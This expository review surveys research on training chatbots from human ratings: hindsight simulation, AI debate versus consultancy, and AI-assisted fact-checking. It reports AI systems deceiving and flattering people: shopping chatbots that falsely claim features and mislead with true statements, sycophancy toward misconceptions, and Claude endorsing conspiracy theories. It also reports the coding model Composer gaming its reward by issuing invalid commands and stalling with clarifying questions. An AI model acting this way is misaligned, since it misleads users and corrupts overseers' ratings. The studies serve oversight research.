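In these formulas, s is one way the world might be, such as the TV having 8K resolution, and z is the shopper's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is how well things would turn out, on average, for that shopper in that world. It depends on z because the shopper's beliefs determine what they buy. The two values differ only in the probabilities they use. b(s | z) is the probability the shopper assigns to s after talking to the chatbot, and P(s) is the probability from a simulator that isn't given the conversation.

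Suppose a TV with an unspecified resolution has a 30% chance of being 8K, and that a suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one is worth −1.

| Chatbot's answer | Shopper's belief that it is 8K | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not specified" | 30% | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes, it's 8K" | 95% | Buys | 0.9 | −0.4 |

The false answer improves the immediate rating but makes the shopper worse off. It increases the overestimation error, as hiding error messages did in the installation example. Unlike the rater in that example, the shopper is wrong about what will happen next, rather than what has already happened.

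In *Machine Bullshit*, the same group later measured how far training on immediate ratings pushes a chatbot towards the second answer. They counted how often the chatbot claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted. When the feature was unspecified, the share rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% after it. When the product lacked the feature, it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. It also rose when the product had the feature, from 87.5% to 97.8%, so the chatbot had learned to claim the feature with much less regard for the facts. The researchers estimated the chatbot's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that it had mostly stopped reporting those beliefs rather than become confused about the facts.

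Paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, was the most harmful kind of misleading language, as in praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After controlling for the other kinds, true utility was 0.49 lower in conversations with paltering before training and 0.89 lower after training. A rater who checked each sentence for accuracy could miss paltering, but a buyer disappointed with the purchase would notice it.

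### Training on simulated outcomes

Letting thousands of people buy the wrong television would be slow and unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated both the people and the outcomes. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, stood in for the shoppers. The method has five steps:

1. The simulated shopper gets a requirement and talks to the chatbots of two stores.
2. It reasons about each conversation and decides what to buy, if anything.
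3. A simulator, also Llama 3.1 70B in the main experiments, produces the outcome, such as whether the purchased item meets the requirement.
4. The simulated shopper, now knowing the outcome, picks the store whose service it found more satisfactory.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 such choices, either through a reward model or directly.

To train on immediate ratings, they skipped the third step. Everything else stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of knowing the outcome.

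To check the stand-in model, the researchers asked 30 people in each of ten scenarios to choose between two stores. The model's choice matched the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small test. A model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten about once in twenty attempts.

In the simulated shop, satisfaction rose and true utility fell as training on immediate ratings went on, while training on hindsight ratings raised both. The researchers found the same pattern in simulated restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Training only in the shop also had some effect on a set of tests for made-up information, where the chatbot's average score was 0.44 before training, 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

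### What human shoppers thought

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the US and gave each of them one of ten shopping scenarios. For each scenario, half the participants got a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half got one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price, and received replies the chatbots had written in advance. They decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it. The table counts returns as regret.

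| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

In the immediate ratings, the worse chatbot scores 0.05 higher, a difference well within chance for groups of this size. After raters learn the outcome, the better chatbot scores more than a point higher than the worse one.

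The reported average and standard deviation of the utility scores give a rough estimate of how many people bought something unsuitable. A score can only be −1 (an unsuitable purchase), 0 or a positive number up to 1, so the two figures together limit the share of −1s. About half of the people who used the first chatbot must have bought something unsuitable, compared with 6% to 15% of those who used the second.

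This experiment comes unusually close to measuring an informed grade. Each person rated the same conversation twice, and the main change in between was that buyers learned one fact about the product. The raters' values presumably stayed the same, and carelessness wouldn't lower one chatbot's ratings by 1.09 points while leaving the other's unchanged. The researchers also removed people who rushed or couldn't explain their ratings.

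The experiment made hindsight look simpler than it is for real buyers. Participants spent no money of their own, and the researchers told them what they needed and then revealed whether they had got it. A real buyer might discover that the 8K set has terrible speakers, or that 8K wasn't worth paying for. Participants who didn't buy learned nothing new, so if a chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase, they had no reason to lower their rating.

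### How much of the outcome a rater needs to see

Liang and colleagues prove that a rater who sees far enough ahead will choose almost as if they had seen everything. Suppose the rater sees N steps of what happens after the conversation. The value of any single step lies between r_min and r_max, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. If the rater chooses according to the standard formula, the probability of preferring one run to another lies within

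σ(β(difference in true value ± γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)))

The term after ± is the most that the unseen future could change the comparison. It shrinks towards zero as N grows. With γ at 0.9 and steps worth between 0 and 1, two futures can differ by at most 10. Up to 9 of that is unseen if the rater sees no further steps, about 3.1 after ten steps and less than 0.05 after fifty. With γ at 0.99, the most they can differ by is 100, and about 60 of that could still be unseen after fifty steps. How long a rater has to wait therefore depends heavily on how much weight γ gives the distant future.

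The theorem assumes that the rater knows what they want and interprets what they see correctly. It also only limits the error, so an extra step doesn't always make the rating more accurate. For example, a crash diet may look better after a month than on the first day, and much worse after a year.

Seeing further ahead also doesn't show a rater what would have happened after a different choice. Liang and colleagues describe a case where hindsight training failed for this reason. A shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The shopper bought it, and the true utility was 0.81. The racks did adjust, so nothing in the outcome would lead a rater to lower the chatbot's grade. The researchers also tried "oracle" hindsight, which gives the rater full information about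 the outcome, but real buyers rarely get that.

### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the simulator isn't given the conversation, so the chatbot can't get a better grade by changing what the simulator predicts. They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own model, which has 7 billion parameters and simulates outcomes less accurately. The table shows the results for one training method, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

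| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, larger simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The weaker simulator preserved most of the benefit, which makes sense if its errors are random. If a simulator reports the wrong outcome 20% of the time, a suitable purchase worth 1 appears to be worth 0.6 on average, and an unsuitable one worth −1 appears to be worth −0.6. The suitable purchase has the higher average as long as the error rate is below 50%, and more training data can compensate for the smaller difference.

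The experiment doesn't separately test consistent simulator errors. If a simulator wrongly gives every expensive TV 8K resolution, the chatbot will earn good grades for recommending expensive TVs, however many outcomes the raters see. This is more likely when the chatbot's own model is the simulator, because the two share factual errors. If the model wrongly treats a herbal remedy as effective, the chatbot would recommend it and the simulated patient would recover. So the argument supports only the narrower claim that hindsight simulation removes the reward for misleading the rater. The simulation doesn't correct the model's own factual errors, and the theorem about longer hindsight doesn't cover simulator errors.

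The shop was also easy to simulate because the outcome was a single fact about a product. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture complicated, multi-stage consequences.

### Outcomes that come too late, too rarely or mixed with others

Some advice can't be judged for weeks or months, and early ratings of it can be wrong. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that an AI designed to seek a relationship with its users improved their mood during conversations by about 2.5 percentage points more than one designed to avoid a relationship. The benefit faded over repeated sessions, and the users' long-term well-being didn't improve. Someone who rated the AI after the first few conversations would have missed both of these results.

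People may be unable to tell what advice did even after waiting to see the outcome. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and questioned them again two to three weeks later. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. About 75% of those who discussed a problem reported following the advice, but their well-being ended up no different from the control group's. The researchers needed the control group to learn this. A participant who felt better after three weeks might have credited the chatbot for a change that would have happened anyway, and one who lost their job might have blamed good advice.

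*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes similar difficulties in judging a hospital system that warned clinicians about sepsis. An evaluator would have to know whether the warnings added anything to existing practice, whether clinicians acted on them, and how results varied over time and between settings. A clinician would not learn any of this from seeing one patient recover.

Rare harms are hard to show to raters because most outcomes look fine. If a piece of advice leads to disaster one time in a thousand, and 100 raters each see one randomly chosen outcome, there is a 90% chance that none of them sees the disaster. Researchers could show raters a simulated disaster, but the raters would then need to know how rare it is.

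Some people never recognize a bad outcome. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, often to partners or family, and frequently regretted it at once. In about 50 others, users came to believe conspiracy theories and other distorted accounts of reality that Claude had endorsed, and many appeared to act on them. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret. Asking them again later would have produced another good rating, because they still held the false belief behind the first one.

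Both groups are a tiny share of the conversations, and the method could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. But the broader ratings follow the same pattern as the ratings of shopping advice. In feedback that users chose to submit, exchanges that could distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. Anthropic reports that when users appeared to have acted on such exchanges, they tended to rate them poorly.

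### Delayed feedback in products

Companies can collect later evidence from real users instead of simulating it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company behind the code editor Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses to its work. The feedback usually arrives within an hour, and the company can release a new version every five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether users keep an edit is a better sign of its quality than an immediate thumbs-up, although they may keep a faulty edit because they haven't noticed the bug yet.

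Composer also learned to avoid penalties for bad outcomes. The company had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The company fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but more informative as the model takes on longer tasks, because users will judge finished work.

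OpenAI has announced a similar aim in less detail. In 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That August, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) repeated that the company was working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". Neither post explains how OpenAI would measure this. The second says the company looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, but returning isn't a hindsight rating, because a shopper may well come back to ask about speakers before discovering that the television lacks 8K.

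## Judges who start from a false belief: what debate between AIs corrects

A rater who wrongly believes that sugar makes children hyperactive may never learn otherwise, and so may keep marking down answers that deny it. If most raters share the belief, hiring more of them won't help. One proposed remedy is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of the rater, so that challenging the false belief always helps one of them make its case.

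### Answers that agree with a misconception

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested how often raters prefer an answer that repeats a false belief. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. A language model wrote one reply that corrected the user and explained the mistake, and another that agreed as persuasively as possible. The researchers generated 4,096 versions of the agreeing reply and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers then compared each pair of replies without looking anything up.

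The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that Anthropic's Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. The reward model behind Claude 2 had a similar weakness, choosing the agreeing reply over the explained correction 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the correction was just a remark such as "I don't think that's right", it chose the agreeing reply for 95% of all misconceptions, though this may partly reflect a reasonable preference for answers that explain something.

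The researchers didn't ask the crowdworkers what they believed beforehand, so the results don't show who already held a misconception and who was persuaded by the reply. Some of the hardest items are debatable, such as the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, and the researchers concede that a few of the claims they labeled misconceptions may be true.

Sharma and colleagues also examined 15,000 choices that crowdworkers had already made between replies in hh-rlhf, a public dataset that Anthropic has used for training. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply they chose. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

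Later work suggests that much of this preference is harmless. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to score how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They then measured how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right.

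The exceptions are more relevant to misunderstanding. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's raters judge replies to their own prompts, so many presumably believed what they had typed. That might explain Chatbot Arena's large gap, but the two collections also differ in their instructions and participants.

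### How debate and consultancy work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In the experiments below, it works like this:

1. Two copies of an AI receive a question with two possible answers, and the researchers assign one answer to each.
2. The judge, who is the rater in this procedure, records an initial answer and how confident they are.
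3. The debaters argue for their answers over several rounds and respond to each other. In some versions, the judge can ask them questions.
4. The judge picks an answer.

If a developer uses debate for training, the winner gains exactly what the loser loses. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to look for the most convincing true arguments. A judge with a false belief then hears a case against it that they might never have looked for.

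Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge can question it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. In both consultancy and RLHF, a person has to grade one AI's case without being able to check it, but the consultant is explicitly told to argue for wrong answers.

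In a study by Michael and colleagues, debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't, and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. When the debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team, judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. When GPT-4 took their place, judges' accuracy did not differ between the two procedures.

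These judges rarely started from a false belief. In 91% of the debates, they began between 45% and 55% sure of the right answer, because they had not read the science-fiction stories the questions were about. The experiment therefore tests whether debate informs people who know nothing about a question, which may be easier than correcting people who think they know the answer.

### COVID-19 claims judged by believers and sceptics

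In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with strong existing views. From a survey of 650 people in the US, they selected 34 who held mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Experts had determined the correct answers by checking the claims against scientific papers.

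OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, but the judges saw only what it cited. Each session had three rounds, and judges could ask questions or criticize the arguments. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each procedure.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead at the end |
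|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate's lead over consultancy was not statistically significant for sceptical judges (p = 0.2). Rahman and colleagues write that debate helped mainstream judges most, but it raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. Its lead over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. This difference between the groups could be chance, since a direct test of whether they responded differently gave p = 0.13.

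Consultancy's small overall change hides large movements in both directions.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

When a judge started out right and a single AI consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge gave up the right answer about half the time. Mainstream judges ended up right in 39.5% of these sessions and sceptical judges in 60.9%. In debate, judges who started out right changed to the wrong answer only about 15% of the time.

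Judges also became overconfident after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate. After consultancy they scored 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

The comparison favoured debate in one respect. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges also had more practice by then. Their initial accuracy was only slightly higher, but thoughtful judges may benefit more from an argument than careless ones.

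### Science questions built around a false belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tied the false belief more closely to the question. They chose ten developments in science and technology that many people haven't heard of, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. For each development, they wrote a true and a false general statement, and ten pairs of specific statements that fit them.

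For example, the false general statement about supersonic aircraft was that nobody has built a reliable one. A judge who accepts this should find it plausible that the US only funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. In fact, the US banned such flights. A judge who knows that supersonic airliners existed finds the ban easier to believe.

The researchers collected 507 human judgements across five experiments. About half the judges started from the false general statement. Judges picked a specific statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. In the consultancy experiment, judges questioned a single copy instead of reading a debate.

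| Judge's general belief | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 61.7% to 70.2% | 60.4% to 58.3% |
| False | 20.0% to 44.4% | 37.5% to 34.4% |
| All | 41.3% to 57.6% | 51.3% to 48.8% |

Of the 92 judges who read a debate, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four did the reverse. The overall gain was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but neither group's gain was significant on its own, and judges who started from the false belief still did worse than guessing. Among the 80 judges in consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

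The evidence here that debate beats consultancy is weaker than the headline result suggests. With groups of this size, the difference between the final accuracies of 57.6% and 48.8% could be due to chance. Debate's gain looks larger partly because its judges happened to start 10 points lower. People who start below 50% on a two-way question can also improve just by becoming unsure and guessing.

### Why the groups gained differently

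Judges with a false belief seem to benefit most from debate in Carro and colleagues' results, while the two groups benefited equally in Rahman and colleagues'. Most of this difference comes from how many judges were wrong at the start. If a is the share of judges who are right at first, c is the share of wrong judges whom debate corrects, and h is the share of right judges whom it misleads, then

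gain in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ah

The published figures are detailed enough to calculate c and h for each group.

| Group | Right at first (a) | Wrong judges corrected (c) | Right judges misled (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | 64% | 43% | 13% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | 62% | 46% | 17% |
| Carro and colleagues, true belief | 62% | 33% | 7% |
| Carro and colleagues, false belief | 20% | 36% | 22% |

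Within each study, debate corrected nearly the same share of wrong judges in both groups. Carro and colleagues' judges with a false belief gained 24 points because 80% of them were wrong at first. If only 20% of Rahman and colleagues' sceptics had also been right at first, with the same c and h, they would have gained about 33 points instead of 7. The last row is uncertain because only nine judges in that group were right at first, and two of them changed their minds.

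The starting points differed because the researchers chose their questions differently. Rahman and colleagues sorted people by their broad views on the virus, vaccines and masks, but many of the claims don't follow from those views. Someone who distrusts vaccines can still know that talking releases tiny droplets. The sceptics were therefore nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges before either procedure began. Carro and colleagues wrote their false statements to fit the false general belief, and about two-thirds of their judges' first answers matched the judges' general beliefs.

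However, Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, where beliefs are likely to be weak. Before the debate, judges rated their confidence at 58 out of 100 on average. Many had probably formed their false belief when the survey asked them to choose, and people may give up such a belief more easily than one they have defended for years.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate corrected fewer of the mistaken judges who were more confident at the start: 61.5% of those with low confidence, 50.0% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those who were at least 70% sure. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the most confident group, but the difference from debate wasn't significant. Neither study recruited a group of judges who confidently held a false belief that directly determined the answer, which would be the hardest case for debate.

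### Related questions

A correction is more useful if it carries over to other answers. Carro and colleagues tested whether this happens by having 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another question on the same topic. For example, a judge might read a debate about the 1970s ban and then have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

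Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, which was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). The paper still describes this as a benefit that transfers, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% that judges reached on the question they had read about. But the uncertainty on that comparison ranges from 13 points worse on the related question to 15 points better, so the data are consistent with anything from complete transfer to none. The two questions may also have differed in difficulty.

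### Voting after a debate

Combining several judges' answers gave the highest accuracy in the human experiments. Carro and colleagues used existing answers to form 72 artificial groups of three judges who had read the same debate. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

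Most of that rise came from the debates. In the three experiments that supplied the votes, individual judges were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate, so weighted voting added perhaps 7 points. Weighted votes were right 86.1% of the time when most of the group had started from the true general belief, but only 44.4% when most had started from the false one. Voting did not remove the error that most of the group shared, and statistical methods for combining grades have the same problem.

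Weighting judgements by confidence makes sense only if confident judges are more often right. That was true after debate, where accuracy was 61.3% across all judgements and 75.0% among judges who were at least 85% sure. After consultancy, confidence rose without any gain in accuracy, so weighting might not help much.

When groups of people discussed a debate for 3 to 10 minutes afterward, their accuracy did not measurably improve, going from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence kept rising.

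### Weaker AI judges

Replacing human judges with AI would make debate much cheaper. Carro and colleagues tested eight language models as judges, all less capable than the debaters. Without instructions about what to believe, most of the commercial models were right on 84% to 93% of the questions before the debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop wasn't quite statistically significant.

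The researchers also instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate if its assigned belief was true, but its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% if the belief was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. It is unclear whether these changes resemble a person changing their mind. The instructions told each model to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons, so a model that kept the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

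Adding more AI judges didn't help much either, and panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge alone in holding the true belief gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while a judge alone in holding the false belief adopted the correct answer only 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models reversed this pattern, but the researchers had also given their members different personal backgrounds, so either the mix of models or the backgrounds could be responsible.

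In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debate, about as often as the human judges, and 78.5% of the time when it played people with the same backgrounds and COVID-19 views as those judges. By contrast, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that human judges beat AI judges in every procedure tested. The judges couldn't see the story being debated, so an AI judge couldn't rely on facts it already knew.

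### Objections to debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019) warned in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that a compelling lie might defeat the correct answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a harder version of this problem, the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater builds a case so long and tangled that the opponent knows it contains a mistake but can only guess where.

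Supporters reply that debate should work better as debaters become more skilled, because both sides improve. Michael and colleagues found some evidence for this in their judges' mistakes. In 46% of the mistakes after human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater would find. In 52% of the mistakes after human consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a better consultant would do more often. But in a debate about a short story, a debater can quickly expose a lie by quoting the text. Obfuscated arguments are a threat mainly in long technical disputes, which none of these experiments included.

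Debaters could also learn to exploit a judge's biases. The debaters in both human studies didn't know what their judges believed, and nobody had trained them against those judges. When Rahman and colleagues told debaters their simulated judges' views, accuracy was slightly higher than when they withheld them (78.5% compared with 77.3%). This is mildly reassuring, since both debaters had the same information and could use it against each other.

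Debate faces a tougher test in training, which rewards whatever wins over the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that an AI critic kept a weak judge's grades accurate for longer, but they warn that an unconstrained critic can also learn to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues mention one possible defence, a jury of judges who don't all have the same weakness, but they tested juries only against untrained debaters.

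A further objection is that debate has often failed when the debaters had no hidden text to quote from. Carro and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's success depends on whether a critic can help the judge check the answer. Carro and colleagues report that debate helped in that study only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

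Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks. That fits their results with human judges, who had no text hidden from them but knew little about the topics and weren't allowed to look anything up. Rahman and colleagues' judges couldn't see the sources either. Debate would probably do less for a specialist who already knows the evidence and has misinterpreted it.

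Elasky and colleagues also point out that consultancy can be an artificially weak baseline, because researchers force the consultant to defend answers it would not endorse. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges ended up right in 84% of the sessions where the consultant argued for the right answer and 37% of those where it argued for the wrong one. If judges responded the same way to a consultant that was right about 70% of the time, they would match the 70.1% accuracy they reached with debate, and with a more reliable consultant they would exceed it.

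An AI assistant that gives raters a single verdict could therefore be more useful than two debaters if it is usually right. But its mistakes would be more dangerous, because judges have little defence against them.

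## Fact-checkers helped by AI: evidence compared with verdicts

An AI assistant can mislead raters much as a lone consultant misled judges, but developers can choose how much of the assistant's work raters see. The assistant might list flaws in an answer, find sources, or give a verdict on whether the answer is correct. Raters who see a verdict can accept it, along with any misunderstanding behind it, while those who see only sources still have to reach their own conclusion.

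### Critiques that find flaws and invent them

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) asked people to list the flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some raters also saw up to eight critiques written by a language model, which they could adopt or edit. They listed about 50% more flaws than those without them. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and raters found the intended flaw in 45% of these with critiques and 27% without.

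The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged which criticisms were valid. The share that were valid hardly changed, at 71% with help and 73% without. With help, raters made 0.96 valid criticisms per summary, up from 0.62, which implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. Help also lowered the average grade of model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Reports of minor flaws increased the most, so it isn't clear that the lower grades were closer to the raters' informed grades.

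McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code. Contractors hid bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then ranked critiques of the altered programs. OpenAI used the rankings to train a critic called CriticGPT. It caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent 50 minutes on a review, but it also reported imaginary bugs and trivial problems much more often. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone. They reported imaginary and trivial problems less often than CriticGPT did, but more often than contractors without its help. Longer critiques were more likely to include both the real bug and an imaginary one.

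The researchers also ran an AI critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who saw the critique said in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's grade. Second raters working without critiques gave similarly low grades to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison is loose because the 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to, and some reviewers may have believed a flaw the critic invented.

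Finding more flaws doesn't guarantee better grades. In another test, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program from a pair without running either, and critiques from an early critic made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics may replace human biases with new, consistent ones. For example, if many raters read critiques from the same model, they may all mark down a correct program for a bug that doesn't exist.

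### Which parts of a fact-check to show

At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of an AI's work help raters. The raters had to decide whether a sentence written by Gemini was accurate. The AI assistant checked each sentence in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for evidence about each claim.
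3. It selected word-for-word quotations from the results.
4. It explained whether the quotations supported each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The AI made 50 attempts at each sentence. Its final verdict was the majority verdict among the attempts that followed the required format, and its confidence was the share of those attempts that agreed with the majority.

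The test used 1,918 sentences from real conversations. The researchers treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the correct answer. The other raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. They had no special skill in fact-checking but could search the web themselves. Working alone, the AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and the average rater on 75.1%.

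Jain and colleagues then focused on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these. There were ten separate groups, averaging 72 raters each. One group worked without help, and each of the other nine had a different form of help. The table shows six of the ten groups. The paper gives some results only as overall averages or regression coefficients, and the figures marked "about" are calculated from those.

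| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, explanation and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Quotations, explanation, verdict and confidence | about 69% | 84% | about 46% |
| Verdict and confidence | about 68% | about 78% | about 53% |
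| Two full fact-checks for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | about 69% | about 59% |

Raters who saw the explanation and verdict gained about 15 percentage points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues call this loss over-reliance, meaning that raters did worse with a mistaken assistant than they would have alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

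Quotations without a verdict improved raters' performance by 8 points when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Search results alone made no significant difference in either case. The opposing fact-checks, a one-round debate, neither helped raters nor caused significant over-reliance. This was a weak version of debate because nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides and raters had to read twice as much text.

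Like other shared errors, over-reliance makes majority voting less useful. If each of five raters has a 61.5% chance of being right, the majority is right 71% of the time, but this falls to 41% if a mistaken AI verdict lowers each rater's chance to 45%.

### How firm the finding is

The evidence that verdicts cause over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. Raters did significantly worse on the AI's mistakes when they saw the explanation and verdict, with or without the confidence score (p < 0.001). The overall gain from quotations (p = 0.023) was one of nine comparisons with unaided raters, so it would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Raters also did significantly better with quotations than with the opposing fact-checks or the verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than with the other forms of help.

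The table leaves out three forms of AI help: an explanation without a verdict, an explanation with a confidence score, and a verdict alone. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw one of these did an estimated 4 to 8 points worse than unaided raters. None of these drops was statistically significant, but a moderate effect could easily go undetected in groups of about 72 people, so the results don't show that a verdict alone is safe.

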